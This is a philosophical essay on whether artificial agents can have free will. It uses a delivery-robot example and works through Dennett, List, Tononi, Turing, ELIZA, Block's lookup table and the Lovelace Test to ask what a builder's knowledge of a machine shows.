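# Free will in artificial agents: the proposed tests and what a builder's knowledge shows

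## What it means to ask whether a machine has free will

Free will is the capacity of an agent to choose among alternatives and to control what it then does. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about what this capacity is and whether people have it. A much smaller literature covers free will in artificial agents, meaning software and robots that take in information and act towards goals. A recurring objection in this literature is that whoever built the machine knows how it works, so the builder, at least, cannot be fooled by the appearance of choice.

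Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes across town, and it takes the longer one. A passer-by who sees it most days has noticed that it uses the short street at weekends but avoids it on school mornings just before nine. She concludes that it prefers to keep clear of the children, and that this morning it had a choice and made one. The engineer who built the robot explains that its software takes the travel time in minutes, adds 0.2 for every pedestrian it expects on the way, and picks the route with the lower total. The short street would take 6 minutes with 41 pedestrians, for a total of 14.2, and the long one 11 minutes with 3 pedestrians, for a total of 11.6. With those numbers, the engineer says, the robot could not have gone the other way. A third account describes the options as the robot's decision program represented them. For a fraction of a second, its memory contained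 two routes, both marked as available, and a procedure for picking one. Nothing in it marked the short street as impossible, because ruling out a route beforehand would have left the program with nothing to compare.

The three accounts agree about what happened that morning but differ over the word "could". The passer-by means that the short street was open and that the robot is able to drive down it, while the engineer means that the same numbers always produce the same turn. The accounts also differ over whose choice it was, because the engineer picked the figure 0.2.

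### Determinism and the two classic requirements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) treats "free will" as a term of art for a particular sort of capacity to choose a course of action from among alternatives. Philosophers disagree about which sort, and much of the disagreement concerns determinism, the thesis that a system's complete state at one time fixes its later states. *Freedom of the Will*, a Lumen Learning textbook chapter, defines determinism for the whole universe as the thesis that a full description of the past, together with the laws of nature, entails every future event. That definition doesn't mention freedom, so the claim that determinism rules out free will needs a further argument. Incompatibilists think they have one, while compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true.

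The engineer's robot is deterministic in a more limited sense than the universe might be. Whether or not atoms behave deterministically, the same software given the same inputs produces the same route. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, remarked that quantum indeterminacies in a digital computer cancel out instead of accumulating, unless someone builds in an amplifier, such as a radium randomiser.

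In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 59.16 percent of the 1,758 professional philosophers who answered the question on free will accepted or leaned towards compatibilism (PhilPeople, *Free will*). Another 18.83 percent favoured libertarianism, which in this debate means the incompatibilist view that people have free will, and 11.21 percent favoured the view that there is no free will. Across the narrower set of departments used to compare the 2009 and 2020 surveys, the compatibilist share rose from 59.08 to 62.81 percent. List (2025) cites the 2020 survey in *Can AI systems have free will?* and argues that if compatibilism is correct, deterministic hardware does not by itself exclude free will. The survey question did not mention machines, however, and a compatibilist can still deny on other grounds that a robot has free will.

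Those other grounds usually come from one of two requirements. The first, alternative possibilities, is that two or more courses of action must be open to the agent when it chooses. The second, the source condition, is that a free action must originate in the agent and not in someone or something else. *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will* divides conceptions of free will by which requirement they treat as primary. It also quotes a passage from the philosopher Robert Kane in which both appear together, as they do in ordinary thinking. We feel that several paths lie before us and that the choice among them is up to us.

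An agent can meet one of these conditions, having alternatives or being the source of the act, without meeting the other. Martin Luther, told to renounce his criticism of the Church, is supposed to have said that he could do no other. Dennett later used this as an example of a free act without alternatives, since Luther was plainly the author of what he did. List disagrees, arguing that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) describe a case where the source condition fails. A voter has weighed her reasons and is about to decide when somebody aims a magnetic field at her brain and makes the relevant neurons fire. This produces a decision, but it is not hers. One can doubt that the robot had alternatives, because its sums could come out only one way, and that it was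 the source of its act, because somebody else chose the 0.2.

### Three ways of predicting a chess computer

Dennett's paper provides the standard terms for describing how the passer-by and the engineer differ. He identifies three strategies, which he calls stances, that someone playing against a chess computer might use to predict its next move.

A player who takes the *physical stance* would start from the state of the machine's circuits and use the laws of nature to work out what the electricity does until a move comes out. This would work in principle, but the calculation would be too long for anyone to finish. People mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when the machine won't answer or isn't plugged in, and it is the only one of the three stances from which they can predict a malfunction.

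From the *design stance*, the player ignores the physics and relies on what each part is for. Someone who knows the program can predict the machine's reply by following the instructions, provided that everything works as designed. The parts can be as large as units that generate strategies and test consequences, or smaller, such as multipliers and dividers, or even transistors and switches.

A player who takes the *intentional stance* also assumes that the machine is well designed. He credits it with goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and information about the board, and predicts that it will make the most rational move. This is riskier, since any flaw in the program's play can falsify the prediction. But Dennett thought it was the only workable method for the best chess programs of 1971, because they had "become too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance."

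That remark weakens a simple version of the builder's objection. The designers had written those programs, yet when they played against them they were in the same position as any other opponent. For Dennett, the stance depends on a person's role. An opponent takes the intentional stance, a redesigner the design stance, and a repairman the physical stance, so one engineer can take all three at different times without contradicting herself. He adds that the intentional stance works regardless of how a system originated, what it is made of, and whether it is conscious or deterministic.

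But it is also easy to explain behavior by beliefs and desires, even for very simple devices. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett gives such an explanation for a thermostat: it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise the temperature. Few people would credit the thermostat with a choice on that basis. Bennett contrasts it with an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A mechanical account would probably find nothing that these movements share and other movements lack, so describing them all as "seeking food" identifies a pattern that the mechanical account would miss. A mechanical account of the thermostat misses no such pattern, because one temperature-sensitive switch explains everything it does. The delivery robot, with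 its single formula, is more like the thermostat than the passer-by supposes.

Dennett claimed only that people can predict certain systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and he considered it misplaced to ask whether the chess computer really has any. Getting from that claim to free will takes a further argument. List supplies one with his three conditions for free will: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control.

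### Levels of description, and programs that nobody wrote

A stance is a strategy that somebody adopts, whereas a level of description is how finely somebody describes a system. The same system can be described at several levels. List gives the example of a computer, which an engineer can describe as electricity flowing through microchips, as many binary logical operations, or as a set of applications. Software engineers could not do without the last description. For some AI systems, List adds a still higher level, at which the system has goals and represents its surroundings. The robot's voltages, its two sums and its avoidance of crowds are the same event described at three levels. List holds that the low-level description does not make the high-level one false, just as facts about neurons do not make it false that a person voted for a reason.

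Tononi and colleagues agree that to explain the decisions of an intelligent, autonomous robot, one must look at its high-level program, not its transistors. But they deny that this makes the high level a cause. They argue that if the transistors exist in their own right, and each of their states is enough to produce the next, then goals and reasons are "carried along for the ride", however useful they are in explanations. The dispute is over whether being indispensable to an explanation is enough to make something a real cause, and much of the argument about machines depends on the answer.

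Levels matter to the builder because different methods of building give access to different levels. In symbolic AI, the dominant approach in the second half of the twentieth century, programmers wrote explicit rules over representations that they could read. The dominant approach now uses neural networks, which consist of very many numerical settings that a training procedure gradually adjusts until the outputs fit the data. List notes that such a network does not by itself come with a symbolic interpretation.

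In the robot described above, the engineer can point to the line of code that contains the 0.2. Suppose her company builds a second version by training a network on records of past deliveries. This robot also takes the long route at ten to nine on a school day, but no line of its code mentions pedestrians. The engineer knows the network's structure, its training data and the score that training raised. She would have to experiment, much as the passer-by did, to find out whether the robot is responding to the crowd, the parked cars or the day of the week.

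*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum essay on large language models (networks trained on text), draws the contrast in Dennett's terms. It says that programmers normally understand their software through what they designed it to execute, but that the intentional stance is the best tool available for explaining language models. This may overstate how hard it is to see inside the networks. List cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual "space neurons" in language models that reliably encode coordinates, so people can recover parts of a trained mechanism by looking for them. Whether a system was written or trained also doesn't settle whether it is predictable. Programmers wrote Dennett's chess machines by hand and could not foresee their moves, while a trained network can be exactly as deterministic as the pedestrian formula.

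### Four questions that people run together

Showing that a robot believes it has free will does little to show that it has it. In a 2022 paper that List discusses, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Lenore Blum define free will as the ability to violate physics. They conclude that a deterministic entity in a deterministic world cannot have free will as people usually understand it, but argue that it could still "rightly and firmly believe" that it does. People can also be wrong about their own agency. Tononi and colleagues mention experiments in the style of the psychologist Daniel Wegner, which manipulate delays and what subjects see until they are convinced that they moved a hand that the experimenter moved. They add, fairly, that an illusion under special conditions does not show that ordinary deliberation is an illusion. If a machine prints "I chose this freely", that is evidence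 only about what the machine prints.

Whether the robot is *conscious* is a further question, on which there is deep disagreement. List holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. An observer can describe free will from outside, in terms of goals, options and control, whereas consciousness is what it is like, for the system itself, to be that system. He imagines a philosophical zombie, which functions like a person and chooses and controls its actions but experiences nothing, and a passive "experience machine", which has experiences but chooses nothing. Free will and consciousness may well go together in animals, but he considers that a contingent fact about biology. He also separates them because he prefers definitions with few built-in assumptions. He accepts that the separation would fail if someone showed that acting on beliefs and desires itself requires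 consciousness.

Tononi and colleagues start instead from integrated information theory, their theory of what consciousness is, which holds that free will requires consciousness. On their account, a person acting freely must consciously imagine alternatives, weigh reasons, decide, and control the action. A driver absorbed in music on an empty highway is conscious and steers well, but she exercises no free will until it occurs to her that she could turn off the highway. Her freedom depends on having alternatives in mind, and physical indeterminism that left two paths open to her car would not add to it.

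They then argue that a digital computer cannot have such a fork, even if it duplicates everything a brain does. Their example is a system of four logic gates and a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates it, so that the two do the same things. The theory assigns every system a value for integrated information, which is zero when the system's causal workings reduce completely to those of separate parts. The four gates score above zero. The computer as a whole scores exactly zero, so according to the theory it does not exist as one thing and therefore cannot cause anything as a whole. The authors say that the computer's size makes no difference, and they leave aside neuromorphic (brain-like) and quantum hardware.

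If this is right, no test of behaviour could show free will in a robot that runs on an ordinary processor. But this conclusion depends on the theory's account of existence, not on any difference in what the four gates and the 117 gates do, so a reader who doubts that account has no reason to accept the conclusion. Both sides agree that free will is compatible with predictability, which matters for everything the builder might say. List thinks free choices can be predictable because they have intelligible reasons behind them, and Tononi and colleagues write that genuine free will is "fully compatible with full predictability."

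The final question is whether the robot is *morally responsible*. Most philosophers tie responsibility closely to free will. List treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought.

### What the builder knows

The engineer knows things that the passer-by doesn't, and "she knows how it works" covers three of them.

The builder may know the robot's *mechanism*, meaning the formula, or at least the layout of the network and how the training went. She may know its *future behaviour*, for example that it will take the long route again tomorrow at ten to nine. She may also know the *purposes* behind its design. The company may have included the 0.2, for instance, to reduce complaints from parents.

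Someone can know how a system works, what it will do, or what it is meant to do without knowing the other two. The chess designers Dennett describes wrote their program but could not work out its moves. List's friends know his preferences, so they correctly predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink at every restaurant, though they know nothing about his neurons. The company that trained a network knows what purpose it intended, but may be unable to say how the network serves that purpose, or whether it does.

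Knowing a robot's mechanism, its future behaviour and the purposes it was built for also raises doubts about different parts of the idea of free will. An engineer who knows the mechanism may be tempted to say that the formula fully explains the robot's action and that calling it a choice adds nothing. If the engineer knows in advance what the robot will do, it seems unable to do otherwise. Knowing the purposes raises doubts about the source condition, which requires a choice to originate in the agent. If the robot avoids children only because the company wanted it to, the choice may look like the company's.

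Of these, only the last, the reason for the 0.2, has much to do with being the builder. A stranger with the source code and enough patience can learn the mechanism, and the passer-by already predicts the route rather well. Tononi and colleagues expect that a fast enough computer could one day predict even a person's choices by simulating her neurons, though nobody built her. The reason for the 0.2 lies in the company's history with the parents, so a stranger who took the robot apart could only guess at it.

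## The argument that a builder cannot be fooled by the machine

The engineer who knows the delivery robot's formula can explain every turn it makes without mentioning a choice. It is easy to infer from this that there never was a choice, and that the passer-by saw one only because she had not looked inside. This argument draws on writers who were mostly discussing intelligence or understanding, not free will, and some of them would have rejected the conclusion.

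### Where the argument comes from

Alan Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" in his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery". Proudfoot (2014) explains in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* that the application of such a concept depends partly on the observer's reactions. Turing wrote that if we can explain and predict what a thing does, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in it. One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

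Turing illustrated this with an experiment that uses a "paper machine", a set of instructions for playing chess that a person carries out by hand. A weak player, C, exchanges moves with another room, where his opponent is either a second weak player, A, or the paper machine, operated by B. C may find it quite difficult to tell which of them he is playing. B knows that the machine's moves are the results of a calculation, even when C takes them for an opponent's ideas, because B has followed every rule himself.

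In a BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), Turing said that a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will, although its program completely determines what it does. A builder could produce this appearance with a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but Turing thought even this was unnecessary, because a builder can easily make a machine that looks random to people who don't know how it is put together. In a later chapter on Turing and free will, Proudfoot quotes an example from the 1948 report, using the digits of π where another machine would throw dice. A robot that turned left on odd digits and right on even ones would go left, left, right, left, left, left, right, right. A bystander would see no pattern, but the builder could work out the thousandth turn in advance.

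Turing saw two possibilities: our feeling of free will is an illusion, or free will is real but we cannot tell from behaviour whether something has it, in which case even a perfect imitation is "a mere sham". He said he did not know how to decide between them, and he did not conclude that the builder is right and the bystander wrong. He also doubted that builders know as much as they think they do. A person can give a machine orders without understanding what they will lead to, just as a person can plant a seed without understanding germination.

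Joseph Weizenbaum was less hesitant about the effect of learning how a program works. At MIT he wrote ELIZA, a program that carried on typed conversations in English. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) quoted the maxim that "to explain is to explain away" and thought it truest of programs like his. Once someone explains a program's inner workings plainly enough, he argued, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer stops classing it as "intelligent" and sees it as a curio. He wrote the paper to change readers' minds about ELIZA in this way.

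In one of his sample conversations, ELIZA runs its best-known script, which made it respond roughly as a psychotherapist would. A user types early on that her boyfriend made her come here, and later that her father is afraid of everybody. The program prints a question about what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father, and she types "Bullies". It then prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program worked by searching for keywords, each of which had templates for turning the user's sentence into a reply. "Bullies" was not a keyword, so the program used a stock phrase followed by one of some earlier sentences containing "my" that it had stored. She would have got the same reply if she had typed "Tuesdays", though it reads as if an attentive therapist had seen a connection between the bullies and the boyfriend.

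In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) wrote in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* that attempts to build systems that pass it had sunk into shallow trickery. They said the makers know "all too well" that they have merely tried to fool people into believing that the systems have minds. Bringsjord and his colleagues instead proposed the Lovelace Test, which depends on whether the designer can account for the machine's output.

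A builder's intentions are weak evidence about what she built. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program, Weizenbaum set out to make a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, not a chatbot, yet ELIZA fooled people. Similarly, a programmer's motive may be only to fool a judge, but that doesn't rule out her building something that does more. Any advantage the builder has over the judge must come from knowing how the machine works.

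### The argument in premises

Put together and applied to free will, the argument runs like this:

1. We credit the machine with choice because its behaviour looks chosen.
2. The builder knows the mechanism that produces the behaviour.
3. Whoever knows the mechanism needs no choice to explain the behaviour.
4. An attribution that survives only in ignorance of the mechanism is mistaken.

Therefore the machine has no free will.

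According to this argument, people's only reason for attributing a choice to the machine was to make sense of its behaviour. The builder can make sense of the behaviour without attributing a choice. So only people who don't know the mechanism still make the attribution, and under premise 4 an attribution that rests on ignorance is an error.

The word "mistaken" can mean that the attribution is unjustified or that it is false. If someone believes it is raining because of a weather app that froze yesterday, her belief is unjustified but may still be true. If "mistaken" in premise 4 means only "unjustified", the argument shows that the robot's behaviour gives us no good reason to credit it with free will. The conclusion that the robot has no free will requires "mistaken" to mean "false".

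Premise 2 is false of many machines. Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and around the same time he suggested having a machine taught by a schoolmaster who is not allowed any detailed knowledge of how it works. The engineer whose company trained a network on delivery records is in a similar position. But a robot could hardly lose its free will because somebody finished analysing its network, so if the argument works at all, it works just as well with a person who *could* come to know the mechanism. The rest of this discussion therefore assumes that the builder has complete knowledge.

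The builder's argument concerns what somebody who knows the mechanism has reason to believe. She may still feel that the machine understands her, as people still see an optical illusion after they have measured the lines. Two reports about ELIZA also give some reason to doubt that knowledge has the effect Weizenbaum described. The Open University quotes him on his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and "surely knew it to be merely a computer program", yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Her request is hard to interpret, since a person can want privacy for what she is typing without believing that anything understands it. Korducki, writing for History.com, reports that users went on attributing understanding, empathy and intention to ELIZA even after they had heard how rudimentary it was. But people can know that a program is simple without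 knowing that the word "bullies" brought up a stored sentence.

### Whether the mechanism leaves anything for a choice to explain

Premise 3 is true in one sense. An engineer with a complete record of what happened in a pocket calculator's circuits can explain, without mentioning addition, why the display shows 12 after someone presses 7 + 5. By List's reasoning about levels of description, it does not follow that the calculator didn't add. The arithmetic also explains why a calculator with different circuits shows 12 as well, which the record does not explain.

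In *Artificial Free Will*, Delarivière takes an example from Dennett. In principle, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could list every instruction it executed before a winning move against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Dennett's explanation was that Deep Blue could recognise and exploit a subtle flaw in Kasparov's game. This explanation lets us predict what would have happened in games that were never played. If Kasparov had defended the weak point, the same program would have looked for something else. We could not learn this from a list of the instructions executed in one game, although someone who knew the whole program could work it out.

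So a builder can do without the word "choice" and still leave out something true. But this reply shows only that a choice could exist alongside the mechanism, and in ELIZA's case there may be none. "It brought up the boyfriend because it saw a connection with the bullies" is also a high-level explanation, and it is false, because the program would have printed the same question after any other word that wasn't a keyword. A builder who looks inside a machine may find that the mechanism supports the high-level explanation, as a calculator's circuits support the claim that it adds, or contradicts it, as ELIZA's rules do. Premise 3 doesn't distinguish between these findings, although the argument depends almost entirely on which one the builder has made.

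The engineer's knowledge of the delivery robot's formula confirms one of the passer-by's beliefs and refutes another. She thought that the robot avoids crowds, and it does. If there had been 10 pedestrians on the short street instead of 41, the street's total would have been 8 instead of 14.2, and the robot would have gone that way. She also thought that the robot was avoiding the children, but the formula counts pedestrians of any age, so 41 pensioners would have had the same effect.

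This leaves open two other objections to the claim that the robot really chose. Tononi and colleagues deny that high-level goals cause anything when the transistors already do. One could also object that the robot could not have taken the short street with exactly the numbers it had, which is a question about possibility and needs separate treatment. The engineer can explain the turn without mentioning a choice, but that does not establish either objection.

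### A neuroscientist in the builder's place

Suppose a neuroscientist knows everything about the brain of a woman who has just turned down a job in another city. He can trace the signals from when she read the offer to when she typed the refusal, without having to mention a choice. Her friends, who know nothing about her neurons, say she chose to stay near her mother, but they are mistaken if premises 3 and 4 are true.

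Premise 4 is about what would survive full knowledge, whoever has it, so it doesn't matter that no such neuroscientist exists. Turing also expected people to react to brains as they do to machines. In a 1952 broadcast that Proudfoot quotes, he said that as soon as people can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, they regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking.

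Anyone who believes that the woman made a choice therefore has to reject one of these premises, and cannot then use it against the robot. The alternative is to find a relevant difference between her and the robot. One candidate is that somebody designed the robot for a purpose. Another is that a conventional computer is not conscious, according to Tononi and colleagues' theory. But these are different arguments, and a person could make either without knowing how the robot chooses its route.

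An incompatibilist can accept the parallel and deny free will to both. Delarivière sets out the reasoning from the source condition, which says that a person acts freely only if she is the ultimate source of what she does. Under determinism every cause has an earlier cause, back to the beginning of the universe, so nobody is the ultimate source of anything. On this view, the woman never had free will. The neuroscientist has found out in detail what was true of her all along, and the engineer has found out the same about the robot. The position is consistent, and pointing out that it also denies free will to people is no objection, because the incompatibilist already accepts that conclusion.

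But the argument now rests entirely on determinism. This incompatibilist would also deny free will to a deterministic machine that had come together by accident and that nobody understood, so the builder and her knowledge no longer matter. The argument is also no longer specific to machines. Delarivière makes a related complaint about Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who held that a program merely passes on its programmer's commitments. He says they assume that the chain of commitments stops with human beings but never explain how human beings originate commitments.

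Libertarians, who think that people do have free will, can't use the builder's argument as it stands either. Suppose the neuroscientist finds that the woman's brain is not deterministic, and that just before she answered there was a 70 percent chance that she would refuse and a 30 percent chance that she would accept. He can still give a complete account of what happened, including the chances, without mentioning a choice. A builder can give a robot the same chances using radium as a source of randomness. Proudfoot notes that a machine with a roulette wheel inside could have behaved differently only in the sense that the wheel might have stopped somewhere else. Turing knew that people sometimes described a computer with a random element as having free will, but said that he would not use the phrase himself. The libertarian needs something besides chance that the woman has and the robot lacks.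 That has to come from a theory of free will, because complete knowledge of the mechanism counts equally against both.

Proudfoot herself draws a very different lesson from Turing's remarks. On the view she finds in them, something has free will if and only if it appears to have it to normal observers in normal conditions, and a normal observer is one who does not know the inner workings. The builder would then be a disqualified judge, not an expert one, and premise 4 would be false. Proudfoot compares free will to colour: an object that looks red isn't a sham just because its particles have no colour. (The philosopher Jack Copeland reads Turing differently, as conceding that a deterministic machine's appearance of free will *is* a sham.)

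The comparison with colour is weaker than it looks. A physicist who knows all about the surface of a tomato still sees red, but Turing observed that the impression of intelligence fades once a person has found out the rules. If the impression fades with that knowledge, it is unclear why we should trust the people who lack it. Proudfoot does put conditions on the observers. For intelligence, they must be free to ask about almost anything, which would expose a program like ELIZA. That rules out crude imitations, but not one so good that only someone who examined its workings would notice.

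Some discoveries would also change the verdict on the woman. Delarivière imagines a device that enters somebody's brain and pushes her muscles, or her reasons, in a particular direction. If the neuroscientist found that such a device had caused the woman's refusal, her friends would stop saying that she chose to stay near her mother. This case would fit premise 4, since their belief was wrong and had survived only because they didn't know the mechanism.

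### Machines that only imitate a choice

Suppose the delivery robot has no software for choosing a route, and a man in an office steers it using its camera. The passer-by was right that somebody made a choice that morning, but the man made it, not the robot. Block (1981) makes the same point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* about a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies to whatever one says into it but has no ability of its own to produce them.

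Or a dispatcher might have typed in a timetable, with the long route at ten to nine on weekdays and the short one at weekends. This robot behaves just like the one with the formula until the first school holiday, when it still takes the long route although the street is empty.

Block's own example is a script that covers every eventuality. English has a finite number of words, so the number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large, well-funded team goes through them and keeps all those in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might imagine what a particular person, such as somebody's Aunt Bertha, would say. The machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. When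 the judge types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and the process continues until the hour is up.

This machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers. The same goes for choice. If the machine makes a clever pun, a programmer put it there as a reply to exactly that conversation. At most turns the machine picks at random among several replies, but this doesn't make the reply its own choice.

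Nobody could build such a machine. Even if the judge spoke only ten times, with only a thousand possible sentences each time, the programmers would have to provide for 10³⁰ conversations. When the mathematician Max Newman put a lookup-table objection to Turing in 1952, Turing answered, according to Proudfoot, that his test was for machines in the real world. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is arguing against the idea that being able to converse sensibly is enough for intelligence.

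A table for the delivery robot would be practical. Suppose there are never more than 100 pedestrians on either street. A dispatcher could then choose a route for each of the 10,201 possible combinations. If her choices always agreed with the formula, the robot using the table and the robot using the formula would always make the same turn. They would differ only internally, because one compares the streets when it reaches the corner and the other looks up the result of a comparison the dispatcher made beforehand.

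Delarivière discusses such cases under the heading "Kludged Free Will". A *kludge* is a programmer's word for a trick that makes a computer appear cleverer or more complex than it is, such as a canned expression of emotion that a program inserts at suitable moments. He retells the story of a vice president of a computer company who mistook a version of ELIZA for a line to an employee's home and thought the employee was being deliberately evasive. Delarivière insists that something is a kludge if it appears to be doing something more complex than it is, not merely because somebody programmed it that way. By this standard people produce kludges too, as Dennett remarked of the insincere expressions of feeling they use to smooth over social occasions.

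Delarivière also claims that a kludge will always show in its performance. If so, a patient observer can detect one without the builder. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, similarly argues against Block that whether a machine has intelligence depends on its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Performance often does expose a kludge. The timetable robot's behaviour exposes it on the first holiday. In another of Block's examples, Jones appears to be playing brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves onto the other's board. His results would eventually expose him, because he can never beat both of them.

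But the behavior of the robot with 10,201 entries never shows that it uses a table, as long as the streets stay within the table's range, and Block's machine works perfectly for an hour. In these cases the builder does know something that the passer-by could not have learned by watching.

### What the builder would have to find

In each of these imitations, the machine seems to have considered something and chosen a response, but a person did this instead. The man in the office did it at that moment, and the dispatcher and Block's programmers did it beforehand. With ELIZA, the user did it. Neither the program nor its author had connected the bullies with the boyfriend, and if anyone did, it was the woman at the typewriter. Weizenbaum said that people themselves contribute the insight and background knowledge they find in such a partner.

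To reach the same verdict on another machine, a builder would have to find either that somebody supplied this particular response for this situation, or that the response does not depend on the consideration it seems to answer. It isn't enough for her to find rules, steps so simple that she could have written them, or a result that the inputs completely determine, because the neuroscientist might find all of these in the woman's brain.

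Block accepts this limit on his own argument and denies that every machine with intelligent designers merely echoes their intelligence. He says that if engineers one day give a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence will be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. He admits that he can't say exactly what kind of "richness" a machine's processing needs, so there will be borderline cases. He is also unsure what he would say if people turned out to work like his lookup table. But he compares the question to asking an atheist what would follow if he himself turned out to be God, and he thinks that common sense and research in psychology both indicate that we don't work that way.

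The engineer has no formula to read for the robot that learned from delivery records, but she can still test whether it only imitates a response to the crowd. She could keep the day and time fixed and change only the number of pedestrians the robot detects. If the robot changes its route, it is responding to the crowd, as the passer-by supposed. If it changes its route only when she changes the day of the week, it learned a timetable in training, even though nobody programmed one.

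Even a robot that passes this check would be far from having free will as Delarivière understands it. He requires reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. He thinks this takes a system that can evaluate its own decisions and revise them when given a good argument. The robot with the formula does weigh the crowd against the extra minutes, but nobody can persuade it that 0.2 is too low for a street full of children, so an engineer has to change the number.

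## The Lovelace Test: output the designer cannot explain

Weizenbaum thought that a builder's explanation of a machine counts against the machine. If he was right, a machine that its own builder cannot explain might deserve more credit. This is roughly the idea behind the Lovelace Test, which Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2001 to replace the Turing test. They named it after Ada Lovelace, whose remark about an unfinished computer is arguably the oldest objection to artificial intelligence.

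### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In 1843 Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed to run on punched cards. In the last note she warned readers not to exaggerate its powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

Lovelace's claim still allows the Engine to produce results that the writer of its instructions does not know. The same note explains how the Engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on the earlier ones. Twenty-five operation cards would be enough however far the sequence was continued, so the Engine would eventually print numbers that nobody had worked out. Lovelace considered this one of its attractions. She mentioned a table of about 295 coefficients describing irregularities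 in the Moon's motion. Astronomers' calculations agreed precisely on only 101 of them, and she said that the Engine would remove the errors.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, responded to a version of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He wrote that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry and assumed that the voltage was the same in two places. He expected critics to attribute such surprises to a creative act in his own mind and give the machine no credit. He replied that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. He thought the critics were wrongly assuming, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

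This is a good answer to the claim that builders always know what their machines will do. But Lovelace never made that claim, and her plan for the Bernoulli numbers assumes the opposite. Turing answers her actual claim in a separate, shorter remark that nobody can be certain his own "original work" did not simply grow from a seed planted in him by teaching.

### Why surprise is not enough

Bringsjord and his colleagues called Turing's response "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to a Stanford Encyclopedia passage that appears in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an interview with Bringsjord. They accepted that computers do things nobody intended, but argued that this happens because programmers aren't clever or careful enough, or because the hardware occasionally fails, and that the computer hasn't originated anything in any of these cases.

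They illustrated the point with a car factory example, which tra38 (2015) quotes at length in *The Lovelace Test Responds*. A robot assembling a Toyota Camry accidentally attaches the spare tyre to the bumper instead of leaving it for the boot. Some designers see the result and think it is the first step towards a new kind of car, half saloon and half sport utility vehicle. The robot has surprised everyone with something valuable, yet nobody would say it had invented a car.

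The blogger asks who invented the vehicle if the robot didn't, since the designers neither had the idea beforehand nor built the prototype. The natural answer is that the designers invented it when they saw a vehicle in the misplaced tyre. The robot wasn't responding to anything that made the tyre's position good, and it would just as readily have put the tyre somewhere useless.

In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, an excerpt from his 2022 book, the engineer Robert Marks distinguishes between a programmer's failure to anticipate a result and her inability to explain it afterward. The first happens all the time, and only the second matters for the Lovelace Test. The chess program's designers in Dennett's 1971 example could not foresee its moves, but after a move they could in principle have traced its steps to find out why it made that move.

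### The three conditions, and a program that fails

The test involves an artificial agent A, its output o, and the human designer H. A passes if and only if:

1. A outputs o.
2. A's outputting o is the result of processes that A can repeat, and not of a fluke hardware error.
3. Neither H nor anybody else with H's knowledge and resources can explain, by appealing to A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions, how A produced o.

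The architecture is how the program's parts fit together, the knowledge base is its store of facts and rules, and the core functions are its basic operations. If a hardware error caused the robot to misplace the tyre, the second condition excludes it. If a programmer's bug caused the mistake, the robot would repeat it on the next car and so pass the second condition, but it would fail the third as soon as somebody found the bug. The delivery robot also fails the third condition, because the engineer can explain its route by citing the formula and the number of pedestrians.

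Bringsjord and Ferrucci had written a storytelling program, BRUTUS, that shows how much a machine can do and still fail the Lovelace Test. Ronald de Sousa, who reviewed their book about the program, *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity*, found the stories intriguing and was impressed that they were in correct English. In the best known, a doctoral student called Dave Striver needs Professor Hart's signature to pass his thesis defence. Hart has praised the thesis, promised to sign it and shaken hands on the promise. At the defence, the other two examiners sign, but Hart sits motionless. Later he is alone in his office, saddened by Dave's failure and trying to think of ways to help him.

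Bringsjord and Ferrucci supplied the insight into how people betray each other and hide it from themselves that a reader might well credit to the author of this story. In passages that Grand Text Auto (2008) quotes from their book, they say that the great themes of fiction must be "mathematized" before a program can use them, and that they think of story generation as theorem proving. For betrayal, this means writing a definition in logic. A simplified version might be that X betrays Y if Y wants something to happen, X has led Y to expect help with it, and X then deliberately prevents it. A program that also has a store of facts about professors, students and theses can search for events that fit the definition, with Hart as X, Striver as Y and the signature as what Striver wants. Further rules turn the events into prose.

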